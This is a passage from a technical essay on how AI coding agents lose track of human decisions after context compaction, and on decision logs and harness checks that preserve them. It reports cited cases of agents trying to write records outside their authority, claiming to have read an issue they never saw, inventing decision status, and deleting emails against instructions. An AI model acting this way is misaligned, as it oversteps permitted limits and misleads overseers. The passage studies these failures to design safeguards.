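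The paper reports accuracy, tool calls, token use and summary length, but nothing about decisions. Its training signal is still promising for preserving a decision's status. Suppose the agent would start work on B if it could see Maya's ruling, but would ask her which database to use if it had only the summary. The two sets of probabilities would differ sharply and the summary would earn a low reward, whereas a reward based only on task success might not penalise it at all.

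That only works if the database comes up soon enough. Jiang and colleagues measure *D* up to the next compaction or the end of the task, so a summary that drops Maya's ruling isn't penalised if the agent spends that whole period on the login page. The training also uses the agent's behaviour with the original text as its standard, even though that behaviour can be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that a model sometimes ignored constraints even with the full transcript. An agent that tends to overlook rulings it can still see would learn to keep overlooking them after compaction.

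## What should a decision log record?

A *decision log* is a record of decisions and their status. People or software keep it separate from the conversation, so compaction doesn't shorten it. People kept such records long before AI agents existed, often for colleagues who had missed the discussion.

### Older formats

One early format is the issue-based information system, which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described in a 1970 working paper. According to Brandes, it was meant for planning and policy debate, and it represents the issues people raise, the positions they take, and the arguments for and against. Maya's database question would be an issue, A and B would be positions, and the migration cost would be an argument against B. All of these existed before Maya ruled, so a record with only these three elements would not show whether she had made a decision.

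Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) proposed *architecture decision records*, which also include a status for each decision. Nygard coined the name, but not the idea of a decision log (*Architecture Decision Record*, Martin Fowler's website). He worried that newcomers to a software project who find a past decision without its reasons might blindly accept or change it, and either may be a mistake.

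Each record is a text file of one or two pages with a title and four sections. *Context* describes the circumstances in neutral language. *Decision* states what the team will do, and *Consequences* lists the results, including the bad ones. *Status* starts as "proposed" and becomes "accepted" once the project's stakeholders agree. If a later record changes or reverses the decision, the team marks the old one "deprecated" or "superseded" and links to the replacement. Nygard doesn't explain how those two labels differ. The team keeps the old record because it is still useful to know what the decision used to be.

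The status line would distinguish Tom's suggestion from Maya's ruling. But "accepted" implies that a group agreed, whereas Maya overruled somebody. Brandes points out that neither format has a place to record which authority settled the matter, what the decision covers, or how to challenge it. A team recording its own choices can manage without these details because it may revisit those choices whenever it likes, but an agent isn't allowed to revisit Maya's ruling. Nygard's format also has no section for rejected options, although a team could mention them under context.

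### Ten questions for a record

Brandes derives a list of ten questions by applying the removal test described earlier to four uses of a record: explaining a decision, *bounding* it (determining how far it applies), re-deriving it and challenging it.

| Question | Uses that fail without an answer | Answer for Maya's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Tom proposed B |
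| Why wasn't the matter already settled? | Explain, bound | The agent argued for A |
| What material did the decider have? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The comparison of A and B, with the migration cost |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Maya |
| Under which rule, and applied how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Maya makes the decisions, and used her own judgement |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | B is final for this service while her condition holds |
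| What does the status not establish? | Bound | Anything about other services |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | Running costs of at most $5,000 a month |
| Can somebody re-derive it? | Re-derive | No, it rests on Maya's judgement |
| Where, and on what grounds, can somebody challenge it? | Challenge | With Maya, on evidence about running costs |

The question about re-deriving the decision may matter quite a lot for an agent. An agent that repeats the comparison will probably favour A again. If the record notes that the ruling was a matter of judgement, the agent has less reason to report the mismatch between its result and the ruling as a mistake.

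Brandes also borrows a timing rule from administrative law, which judges a decision by the reasons the decider relied on at the time. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. An agent that has to explain Maya's choice two days later could easily make up a plausible reason she never had. One of Brandes's checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. For agents, a better deadline would be the next compaction, which might come only minutes later.

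The list is a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown that it is the right one. Brandes wrote the questions with their own existing format in mind, and hasn't tested whether such records help readers understand decisions better.

### What software can check

Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record. *Conformance* means that it passes mechanical checks, such as having every required field filled in. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, and *fidelity* means that they are true. *Merits* refers to whether the decision was right. A good record needs adequacy and fidelity, but it can describe a bad decision. Even if Maya was wrong to choose B, the log should show that she chose it.

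Brandes tested what mechanical checks can catch by writing three synthetic records and making 164 copies, each with a single defect. The simplest check compared each copy with a schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields. It rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had emptied fields, missing specialist fields or contradictions between fields. Three further checks caught those 113. These results are weak evidence of how well the checks would work in practice, because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects. The more useful result is that a record with all 19 answer fields blank also passed the schema check.

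Brandes then wrote a false record. In the original, people labelling an item for a dataset had split two to one. The false version changed 15 values so that the labellers appeared unanimous, and it passed all four checks. A procedure that reads only the record can't distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form, so detecting the false one requires other evidence that the decider didn't write.

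An entry that lists B as approved by Maya, when only Tom had suggested it, would pass in the same way. In this case, at least, the stored transcript usually contains the other evidence.

People can also fill in a required field without answering the question it asks. EU law makes online platforms explain why they restrict a piece of content, and a public database collects the explanations. Brandes examined one explanation from each of 25 platforms, using a language model for the first round of grading. Eighteen had no text explaining why the content broke the rule, although the form has a field for that. One platform had filled a required field with "VIDE", the French for "empty". An agent that has to fill in a field for reasons will likewise write something there, whether or not Maya gave any.

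### What agents need besides

Brandes didn't write the ten questions with compaction in mind, and they don't explicitly cover a few things an agent needs. One is the decision in the decider's own words, with a pointer to the message it came from. A paraphrase can turn "running costs" into "costs", and the pointer lets anyone check the original wording. If Maya wrote only "OK, let's go with that", the entry also has to quote the proposal she was answering.

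The log should also list rejected options. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a team asks agents to make slow tools "asynchronous". The word could mean that a tool returns a job number for other programs to check later, or that it notifies them when the job is done, which programmers call a callback. A person picks the job number, and months later somebody wants to "restore callbacks". The specification describes only the job number, so a reader can't tell whether restoring callbacks would reopen a decision. The team may have rejected them as the way to signal completion, or merely left them out as an optional extra that could be added as ordinary work.

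A decision log should record why an option was rejected, because the reason can stop being true. People who want to change the Python programming language write formal proposals. In *proposed amendments to PEP 1*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), argued that a rejected proposal should be revived only if the reason for rejecting it had become invalid. Nobody can apply that rule without knowing the reason. *Rejected ideas PEP* (Eby, 2006) quotes a later exchange in which Thomas Wouters warned that people will keep bringing up an idea if nobody records its rejection.

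Overruled objections need their own entry, separate from rejected options, because an agent could accept that option A was rejected and still object to the cost of moving to option B.

Finally, where several people give instructions, the log needs a separate entry, with its own source, recording who has authority. "Decided by Maya" won't help an agent that has forgotten whether Maya or Tom is in charge. Wang, Hao and colleagues propose a decision record that includes the authorised person, the policy that person acted under, and the reasons. They use "consensus" to mean whatever the authorised people have currently accepted, even if others disagree. By that definition, Maya's ruling stands even if Tom changes his mind and the agent disagreed from the start.

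### Who may write an entry

Agents are well placed to write the log because they are present for every decision, but they can get a decision's status wrong. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) built a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a meeting transcript, picks out the architectural decisions, criticises its own list and drafts a record for each decision. They tested it on five real meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Experienced architects listed 23 decisions from the same transcripts, and the drafts covered about 18 of them.

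But the system sometimes turned tentative discussion into accepted decisions. One student pointed out that their team had only discussed a Python script as a possibility. Another team's draft treated an option as rejected when the team had only discussed it tentatively. The self-criticism step looked for overlapping, fragmented, missing, irrelevant and duplicated decisions, but had no category for decisions nobody had made. The system also added a requirement to support "5000+ Daily Active Users", which it had copied from another project's record.

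Da Silva and Gama don't count the status errors, so the rate of these errors is unknown. In 52 of 55 ratings, students agreed with the decision the system had extracted, but they were judging their own projects and may have filled in gaps from memory. Da Silva and Gama still seem right to recommend that the people involved confirm each decision's status before the draft becomes an official record.

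There is another reason to keep an agent from approving its own proposals. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) observes that an agent checking one of its choices relies on the premises that led to it, so it can simply accept the choice again. The paper's method has the agent report its choices, list alternatives to each, and check them all against the task requirements, instead of asking it which choices were mistakes. If the agent could mark its own recommendation of A as settled, the log would only make its opinion look official, and after compaction the agent might mistake the entry for Maya's.

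One workable rule, which nobody seems to have tested on decision logs, is that the agent can draft any entry but can only mark it "proposed". The entry could become "settled" only if it cited a message from somebody with authority over the question. Software can check who sent the message and whether the log lists that person as the decider, but it can't reliably tell whether "B sounds good" was a decision. When the wording is unclear, the agent should ask Maya to confirm the draft while she is still there. The agent can still make small choices itself, such as where to put a file, as long as it records them as its own and open to change.

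The software should enforce the rule, because some agents will try to get around it. *Quipu* (2026) describes a database that refuses entries outside the writer's authority. It was tested with four Claude models in three trials each. In each trial, the agent had to record five actions, one of which concerned a household in a district the writer had no authority over. In one of the twelve trials, the agent correctly passed that action to the people responsible. In five, it tried to put the record in a part of the database where it had write access, and the software blocked every attempt. Twelve trials of one scenario are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an instruction might not have been enough.

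The log should also keep refused entries. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system in which a single coordinating agent writes to a log that nobody can delete from. Whenever the agent refuses a proposal, it records the rule that the proposal would have broken. A similar entry for Maya's project would show that an agent had tried to record B as settled on Tom's word alone.

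Confirmation by a person is a weaker safeguard when the requests are frequent. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics, who broadly agreed that people should keep the final say over architecture. One participant's company has a document of rules that "only humans can touch". The paper also warns of "fly-by approval", in which people who are often asked to confirm things start agreeing without reading, as they do with cookie banners. Maya will read one draft about a database, but if she has to confirm thirty, many about details such as file names, she will probably stop reading them.

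### The full record for Maya's ruling

The entry below is invented, like the rest of the example. It uses labelled fields because, in Kwon's experiments, they survived summarising better than bracketed asides did.

```
DECISION 7: Database for the web service
STATUS: settled, final unless REOPEN IF is met
CHOICE: database B
DECIDED BY: Maya, who makes the decisions on
  this project (message 2)
RULING: "B, and that's final unless running costs
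  exceed $5,000 a month." (message 41)
SCOPE: this web service
NOT SETTLED: databases for other services;
  deleting the old data after the move
PROPOSED BY: Tom (message 27)
REJECTED: database A, which the agent
  recommended (message 24)
OVERRULED BY MAYA: the agent's objection that
  moving the data to B is expensive (message 38)
REASON: Maya gave none
REOPEN IF: running costs exceed $5,000 a month
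QUESTIONS TO: Maya
REPLACES: nothing
```

Between Tom's message and Maya's, the same entry would have read "STATUS: proposed by Tom, waiting for Maya", with nothing under DECIDED BY or RULING.

| Field | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| STATUS | The agent asks again after the ruling, or starts the migration before it |
| DECIDED BY | Tom goes off B, and the agent takes this for a reversal |
| RULING | A paraphrase widens Maya's limit to costs of every kind |
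| SCOPE and NOT SETTLED | The agent moves another service to B, or deletes the old data |
| REJECTED | The agent recommends A again |
| OVERRULED BY MAYA | The agent reports the migration cost as news |
| REASON | The agent makes up a reason, then finds fault with it |
| REOPEN IF | The agent stays silent at $6,000 a month, or speaks up at $4,000 |
| QUESTIONS TO | Tom answers because he is at the keyboard |

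"Maya gave none" is the accurate answer, even if it looks like a gap to fill, and it affects what the agent should do. If Maya had said she chose B because her team already knew it, the agent would have good reason to tell her if half the team left. Because she gave no reason, the only change that clearly calls for revisiting the decision is the one she named.

### How developers keep such records for coding agents

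In practice the records are simpler. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Seven kept text files of decisions and outcomes, which they consulted themselves and fed into later sessions. One participant gave each new session a specification, the earlier state of the work, the plan and what had been done so far, and also kept a journal of all past decisions. Another switched between windows and couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first one. People forget too, so Maya might need the log as much as the agent does.

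The interviewees were heavy users at one research organisation, and half were interns. The interviews show that some people find such files worth the effort, but not whether the files led agents to reopen fewer decisions.

In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) recommends a file called DECISIONS.md for research software. Each entry records the context, decision, alternatives and consequences. In Barba's sample entry, a team chooses a compressed format for the large tables of numbers in its code because the uncompressed version would run out of memory. The entry also names two other formats and the drawback of each. The agent drafts the entry and the researcher supplies the reasoning. Barba argues that the benefit for agents is that "Settled questions are not relitigated", but doesn't measure this.

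The sample entry doesn't show who made the decision. That hardly matters for a researcher working alone, but if Maya and Tom were working on the same project, the agent couldn't tell which of them had made it.

Barba also thinks the transcript of a long session isn't worth keeping, since much of it may be dead ends. That is probably true if the goal is to understand the code. But Brandes's false record is a reason to keep at least the messages in which people made decisions, because otherwise nobody can check whether the agent's entry is accurate.

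*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes keeping the records in the project's version history instead. Programmers using Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, save each set of changes as a *commit* with a short message. Lore adds labelled lines to that message. A "Constraint" line gives a rule that shaped the change, a "Rejected" line gives an alternative and why it was not chosen, and a "Directive" line gives an instruction for whoever edits the code next. In Stetsenko's example, which concerns users whose sessions expire during long operations, a "Rejected" line rules out longer-lasting logins because they would violate security policy. Before an agent edits a file, it can run a command that lists all the labelled lines from the file's history.

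Lore works well for code, but it would suit Maya's ruling less. It has no line for who decided or whether the matter is settled. Git records who made the commit, but that may well be the agent. A commit also needs a change to save. If Maya rules at ten and the agent first writes code for B at four, the harness may have compacted the ruling away before anyone writes the commit message. Her ruling needs an entry when she makes it, which a plain text file allows.

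Stetsenko hasn't tested Lore but proposes a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one with Lore and one without. One suggested measure is how often rejected approaches come up again. That would be one of the few direct measurements of reopening, but two teams are far too few to separate the log's effect from differences between the teams.

### Upkeep, staleness and small decisions

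The usual objection to a decision log is that people won't maintain it. Nygard accepted in 2011 that nobody updates large documents, so he kept his records short. Stetsenko and Barba reply that agents now do the writing, so a person only has to review it. That reduces the work, but it also makes it easier for people to approve drafts they haven't understood. Barba calls this the most serious risk and doesn't claim that any record prevents it. Longer drafts make it worse, and da Silva and Gama found that their system's wordier records took more effort to review. A ruling is easier to review than an architectural essay because Maya only has to compare one sentence with what she wrote a minute ago.

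Records also go out of date. Stetsenko rightly argues that a commit message stays attached to the change it describes while separate files drift away from the code, but the message can still become misleading. A constraint such as "the login service can't do this" stays in the history after somebody upgrades the login service. Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be outdated, and developers quoted in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted a similar tool that shows where each piece of context came from and warns when it may be stale.

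*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* recommends storing each decision with its dates and the things it depends on, so that software can match incoming news to the decisions it affects. In the paper's synthetic tests, how much of the relevant news was matched to a decision depended on what the record listed. The software would match a bill for $6,000 to Maya's entry, but not an announcement that the makers of B are going out of business, because nobody thought to list that possibility. A log can reduce staleness, but people still have to notice changes it doesn't cover.

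The hardest problem is the number of decisions. Stetsenko notes that choices about how to write a particular piece of code far outnumber architectural ones and are the ones people most often lose. Recording them all would make Maya's ruling hard to find among notes about file names. Wang, Hao and colleagues would require a formal record only for changes with wider effects, such as changes to an interface other software relies on, to who has authority, or to a migration between systems. The practitioners in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion set the level of human oversight based on both how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change.

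Both are good tests for the agent's own choices, but I would not apply them to a principal's. Reopening a decision bothers Maya partly because she has to answer twice, and that nuisance is much the same for a file name as for a database. So the log should probably include everything a principal has ruled on, however trivial, with a full entry for each important ruling and a single line for each of the rest. Wouters suggested much the same for Python's rejected ideas, with a single document that gives each idea a line and explains in another line or two why it was rejected.

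A decision log will still miss choices that agents don't notice they are making. In the example of the "asynchronous" tools, three agents each settled on a different meaning of the word, and each agent's code passed its own tests. As far as each could tell, it had no decision to log. Asking agents to report their choices, as in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, should reveal some of these, but not the ones where the agent never noticed the ambiguity.

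## How does the log reach the agent after compaction, and does the agent obey it?

A decision log helps only if its contents reach the model. The harness can append the log to each summary, reload it as part of a fixed instruction file, leave it in storage for the agent to look up, or check the agent's actions against it before carrying them out. All four methods prevent the summariser from rewording or dropping an entry, but an entry can still fail to reach the agent, or reach it and have no effect.

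### Appending decisions after each summary

Wang and colleagues built an extractor that does this for side constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, processes every user message as it arrives, so it never has to find a constraint in a 100,000-token transcript. It works like this:

1. The model receives the new message, the agent's message just before it, and the list of constraints found so far. It uses the agent's message only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".
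2. For each instruction, the model judges whether it would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. It discards any instruction for which this is unclear. It also leaves out instructions for the current task, one-off corrections and background facts.
3. The model rewrites each remaining constraint as one sentence and adds a short quotation from the message as evidence.
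4. The software adds the constraint to the list unless it is already there.
5. When the harness compacts the transcript, it places the whole list after the summary.

The table shows the results for planted constraints. The researchers measured compliance by having a model choose between two actions, only one of which respected the constraint.

| Transcripts | Constraints on the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
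|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

A model that has lost the constraint still makes the right choice about half the time because there are only two options, so compliance in the chats can be higher than the share of constraints on the list. When the researchers placed the constraint after the summary themselves, compliance was 94.4% to 98.4%, so the extractor did nearly as well as a person would.

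These results are much better than anyone got by improving the compaction prompt, but the test was easier than real use in one respect. By default, each planted constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which practically answers the question in step 2. The extractor did worst on constraints about what the agent may do, catching 88.2% of them compared with 97.1% of preferences. The figures also don't include how many other sentences the extractor put on the list by mistake.

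### Would the extractor catch a ruling?

The extractor might well miss Maya's ruling. "B, and that's final unless running costs exceed $5,000 a month" is a choice, which could count as an instruction for the current task, and the extractor's prompt excludes those. The question about an unrelated request doesn't help much. If Maya next asks about the login page, her ruling still stands but has no bearing on that request, so the model could reasonably answer the question either way, and it discards the sentence when it is unsure.

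A vaguer ruling could do more harm. Suppose Tom proposes B, the agent replies that A would be better, and Maya answers Tom with "OK, let's go with that." The extractor receives her message and the agent's, but not Tom's. It could interpret "that" as A, and the list would then contain the opposite of her ruling, with her own words as evidence.

The extractor could also list "use database B" after Tom's message, before Maya has decided anything, because it collects lasting preferences as well as instructions and treats everyone who writes to the agent as "the user". It would miss a ruling that Maya wrote in a project ticket, because it ignores tool results.

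Changing the prompt could probably fix all this, since the extractor needs no training. A version for decisions would instead have to check whether somebody with authority has settled a question. It would also need several earlier messages, with their writers' names, and a place to record who decided. Nobody seems to have tested such a version. The paired transcripts from the direct test could be used to test it, because they would show both the rulings it missed and the open matters it listed as settled.

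### Reloading an instruction file

Coding agents usually read a file of project instructions when a session starts, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex. A team can write its decisions there without needing an extractor to recognise them.

This works only if the harness reloads the file after compaction. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code in mid-2026 states that most of the content loaded at startup reloads automatically. It recommends putting rules that must survive compaction in the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder. Rules in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md, or rules that apply only to certain files, are less safe because the harness loads them when the agent opens a matching file. They then become part of the history, which compaction summarises.

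A separate DECISIONS.md, like the one Barba recommends, can also be missing from the agent's context after compaction. Claude Code re-reads at most five of the files the agent has used in the session, starting with the most recently modified. If the agent has spent the afternoon changing the login page, the log probably won't be among them. Claude Code also restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. The full entry for Maya's ruling takes roughly 200 tokens, so a log of about 25 such entries would reach that limit.

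The harness may not always behave as documented, however. *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, published in October 2026 by a developer who writes as rulestack, reports on eight compactions. The root CLAUDE.md came back every time. The text of a *skill*, a set of instructions that Claude Code loads for a particular kind of job, was missing after two, although the documentation says that the harness restores it. Both failures happened when the developer resumed the session with a command that runs Claude Code without its interactive screen. Eight trials are too few to show that the root file always comes back. If it went missing one time in ten, it would still come back all eight times about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

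There is less evidence for Codex. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* describes Codex's default compaction method without mentioning AGENTS.md, so a team that keeps its decisions in that file should check that it is back in context after compaction. One easy way is to put a made-up word in the file, compact a session, and ask the agent to repeat the word without opening any files.

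### Leaving decisions in storage

Putting every decision in every input is wasteful if the agent will rarely need most of them. The harness could instead store them and let the agent look them up.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version of this in which the harness saved the full history, including every message and tool result, to a file before each compaction. The harness then wrote an ordinary summary and added the file's location. This did not clearly beat ordinary summaries alone on any of the three benchmarks. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the saved history as without it, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

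The saved file may not have caused the fall. The researchers used only three papers, with two runs per paper in each condition, and this model's runs varied widely at the trigger they used. The agents also had little reason to look anything up, since their own files recorded their progress. A saved transcript might be more useful on Maya's project, where people decide things in conversation. Still, the result suggests that an agent won't necessarily benefit from being able to recover information.

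An agent has to know that information is missing before it will look for it. An appendix to *Persistent Context Graphs* describes two failures in a version of the method that could drop any message, including the user's. In one session, it dropped the GitHub issue that the agent was supposed to analyse. The agent claimed to have read the issue, made up a different problem, and spent about twenty steps searching for files that didn't exist. In another session, the method dropped the record of an edit the agent had just made. The agent came across its own code, concluded that the bug had "already been fixed", and kept repeating this until the session ended. In both cases, the agent could have recovered the missing information with ordinary tools, but according to the appendix it "had no signal that anything needed recovering".

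An index would be a stronger signal than a sentence such as "the full history is in this file", which doesn't indicate that the file contains a decision about databases. If the line "Database: settled, see decision 7" follows the summary, the agent knows that a decision exists and where to find its conditions. A line like that takes about 20 tokens, a tenth of the full entry.

### Letting the harness choose what to bring back

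The harness can also look up the history for the agent. RECAP, the method in *Persistent Context Graphs*, does this by storing the history as a graph. Each node is a message or a tool call with its result, and has an importance score that rises when the agent attends to that text while working. Links connect a piece of text to earlier pieces the model drew on, such as a diagnosis to the test failure it was based on.

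When a request arrives, RECAP gives each node the score

*s* = *z*(importance) + *λ* *z*(overlap) + bonus − penalty.

Overlap measures how many file, function and error names the node shares with the request, with rare names counting for more. The function *z* puts the two measures on the same scale, and *λ* sets how much the request matters. Text that the software has never measured gets a small bonus. Text gets a penalty if it seems out of date because a later passage contains many of the same names and receives more attention.

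RECAP always keeps the user messages and latest edits, then adds the highest-scoring nodes until it reaches its limit. It then follows the links back one step and adds supporting text if there is room. This step might bring back the proposal that Maya was answering with "OK, let's go with that." The researchers didn't test this, and the penalty could make that less likely if later discussion of B makes the proposal look out of date.

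On SWE-Together, a set of coding tasks with a simulated user who gives feedback, RECAP did about as well as Codex-style summaries, scoring 28.5 against 28.7 with one model and 9.0 against 8.1 with the other. RECAP selected text in 0.02 seconds, while writing a summary took 7.67 seconds, but with one of the models it left the agent about three times as much text to read. At 70% of the user's new requests, it restored something it had previously left out. On Lost-in-Conversation, it beat the summaries by 10.0 and 30.8 points. These are good results for general work, but neither benchmark measures whether an agent respects a ruling.

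Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, allows a more direct solution. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes the model's input as a "compiled view" of stored information. The harness keeps a *session*, a record of every message, tool call and result. For each call to the model, a series of small programs selects events from the session and formats them into the input, which the harness discards afterwards. Developers can add programs to this series, so one could insert the current decision log into every input, whatever the summary contained.

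The log should be separate from the session's events. When the kit compacts a session, it saves the summary as a new event and can then remove the events it summarised. If Maya's ruling existed only as one of those events, it could disappear from storage as well as from the agent's context. Lin explains the design but gives no measurements of how agents behave with it.

### Checking the log before an action

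*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a tool that warns a coding agent about a file's history when the agent is about to change it. The tool keeps a text log of five types of event: issues, attempted fixes, confirmed fixes, decisions and general notes. Each attempt is marked as having worked, failed or partly worked. After every new entry, ordinary software, with no language model, summarizes the log for the agent.

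Before editing a file, the agent can call a check that returns four things from the past 30 days: failed attempts to fix something in that file, frequent changes, reversed changes and the most recent decision about it. The check also returns open issues and possibly outdated notes, regardless of age. It doesn't examine the proposed edit, so it can report that an approach has failed but not that the agent is about to repeat it.

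The check would be of limited use for Maya's ruling. It would stop returning her decision after 30 days, or as soon as somebody recorded a newer decision about the same file. It also looks up decisions by file, and the choice of a database doesn't belong to any one file. If the agent created a new file to set up database A, the check would find nothing because that file would have no history.

The project's instructions tell the agent to run the check before each edit, but nothing forces it to. The tool can also run the check just before the programmer's changes are saved to the project's history. By then, the agent has already done the work, and by default the check only gives a warning.

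Malo and Qiu studied their own use of the tool over six months and collected 3,228 events from 27 projects. Of 427 issues that ended with a recorded fix, 86 had at least one failed attempt before it, so there was often an earlier failure to warn about. But they didn't record how often the check ran, whether its warnings were relevant or whether agents acted on them, and they say they have not shown that the check prevents repeated failures. They propose planting known failed approaches in projects and running agents with and without the check, to count the repeats it prevents and the irrelevant warnings it gives. A similar test for decisions would use planted rulings.

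A stricter harness would run the check itself and stop the action if the check failed. Malo and Qiu list moving the check to the agent's tool calls as future work. They cite security tools that already inspect an agent's actions before they run, but those tools look for general dangers such as insecure code. For Maya's project, the harness could hold any command that moves data between databases unless the log contains a settled decision that allows it. That would prevent the worst result of a false settlement even if the agent had misread its context.

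It would do much less to stop the agent from reopening settled decisions. An agent that asks Maya which database to use, or complains again about the cost of moving to B, is only writing a message. The harness could screen messages too, but it would need another model to recognise that a question has already been answered. The decision has to be in the agent's context to keep the agent from asking in the first place.

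### When the decision is in the context and the agent ignores it

Even when the log reaches the agent, the agent may not follow it. Wang and colleagues gave three models the same kind of two-option question under different conditions. The full transcripts were about 100,000 tokens long, with the constraint in the first user message.

| Model | No constraint | Constraint in the full transcript | Constraint placed after the summary |
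|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 99.4% |

A constraint at the start of a long transcript made almost no difference to how Qwen3 and Gemma behaved, but they followed the same constraint nearly every time when it came after a short summary. The two conditions differ in both text length and the constraint's position, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. All three models tested are open, and the strongest current models would probably do better with the full transcript.

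In the extractor's tests, too, the question came immediately after the list of constraints, so the results reflect the best case. A real agent keeps working after compaction, perhaps for another 100,000 tokens, and by the end the list is about as far from the latest request as the constraints in the middle column were. Compliance could therefore fall steadily between compactions, although nobody seems to have measured this.

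Repeating the log would probably help. A harness that builds a new input for every call, as Google's kit does, could always put the log near the end of that input. It could also insert only the relevant entry when a request or tool call concerns the database. But a recent reminder doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey either, since agents in the inbox experiment still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user restated the instruction.

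If the harness inserts only part of an entry, that part should include both the choice and the overruled objection. Otherwise the agent may raise the objection again when it opens the data files.

### Tokens, delay and upkeep

The table gives the main costs of each method. The figures come from different systems, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Text added to each input | Delay | Upkeep |
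|---|---|---|---|
| Appending the log after the summary | The whole log | About 0.05 seconds per user message for the extractor | Correcting entries the extractor got wrong |
| Reloading an instruction file | The whole file, 1,800 tokens in Anthropic's example | Hardly any | Keeping the file short and current |
| Looking decisions up in storage | A pointer or an index, plus whatever the agent opens | At least one extra step per lookup | Little, if the harness saves everything |
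| Checking before an action | Only the warnings | 0.08 seconds per check with 1,500 events | Linking each decision to the files or actions it affects |

The log's size becomes a problem as decisions accumulate. In one of Malo and Qiu's own projects, which had 101 current decisions, the summary that the agent reads at the start of a session had reached about 30,000 tokens. That summary, which included a list of issues, would fill 15% of a 200,000-token context window before any work began. A long log also makes each entry harder for the model to recall. An index with one 20-token line per decision would take about 2,000 tokens.

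Moving the log to the end of every input adds processing. A server can reuse its earlier processing of any unchanged text at the start of the input, but if the log moves at each call, the server has to process it again each time. Over 200 calls, a 2,000-token index would add up to 400,000 tokens of repeated processing. Inserting it only when the user sends a message would avoid most of that.

Delay is a smaller concern if the software is well written. The previous version of ProjectMem's check searched the project's history separately for every event in the log, which took 42 seconds with 1,500 events. Waiting that long before each edit would make an agent practically unusable.

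Upkeep is probably the largest burden, because people and agents have to do it. In Malo and Qiu's study, the software captured only 6% of the events automatically, and somebody had to write the rest. Agents also tend to neglect features that their instructions leave out. ProjectMem has a field for marking that one decision replaces another, but only 9 of 390 decisions used it while the tool's technical description was the only place that mentioned it. Instruction files tend to grow too long, because adding to them is easy and nobody wants to delete anything. Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, and rulestack reports having to cut one from 548 kilobytes to 34.

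A team can combine methods. It could put a one-line index of its decisions in the root instruction file, keep the full entries in storage, and have the harness check the log before the few actions that are hard to undo, such as moving or deleting data. Maya would then have to link decisions only to those few actions.

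## When may an agent reopen a decision marked final?

Maya called her choice of B final, but she attached a condition to it, and she can also change her mind. An agent that treated "final" as permanent would not tell her if the running cost were ten times her limit, while an agent that gave the word too little weight would soon ask her again which database to use.

### Grounds for reopening

An agent has good reason to reopen a settled decision if a principal with authority asks, a condition stated in the decision is met, material new evidence appears, or the record of the decision is doubtful. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for business approvals in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, where an approval can stop being valid when facts, evidence, policy or authority change.

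| What happens | Is it a ground? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Maya writes, "Let's look at the database again" | Yes, she has the authority | Set out the options, and keep B as the current choice until she rules |
| Tom writes the same | No | Tell him that Maya settled this and is the person to ask |
| A hosting company quotes $6,200 a month to run B | Yes, it meets her condition | Tell Maya, and pause any work that is hard to undo |
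| The agent works out again that moving the data is expensive | No, Maya overruled this | Carry on |
| The service holds ten times as much data as the agent had told Maya | Probably, since she relied on a wrong figure | Report the new figure once |
| The log cites message 41, but that message is about the login page | Yes, the record is doubtful | Look for the ruling, then ask Maya if it can't be found |

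The $6,200 quote is a reason to reopen the decision, but Maya never said she would choose A if B cost more than $5,000, so the agent shouldn't switch databases by itself. It could write, "B would cost $6,200 a month to run, which is above your $5,000 limit. Do you still want it? I've paused the data migration." Although a quote isn't yet a running cost, the agent shouldn't wait for the first bill, because by then the data would have moved to a database that exceeds her limit.

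The old argument about migration cost doesn't meet the condition, because moving the data is a one-off expense and Maya already knew about it. Once the quote has reopened the question, however, Maya has to include the migration cost in the comparison again and weigh both expenses together, which she hasn't done before.

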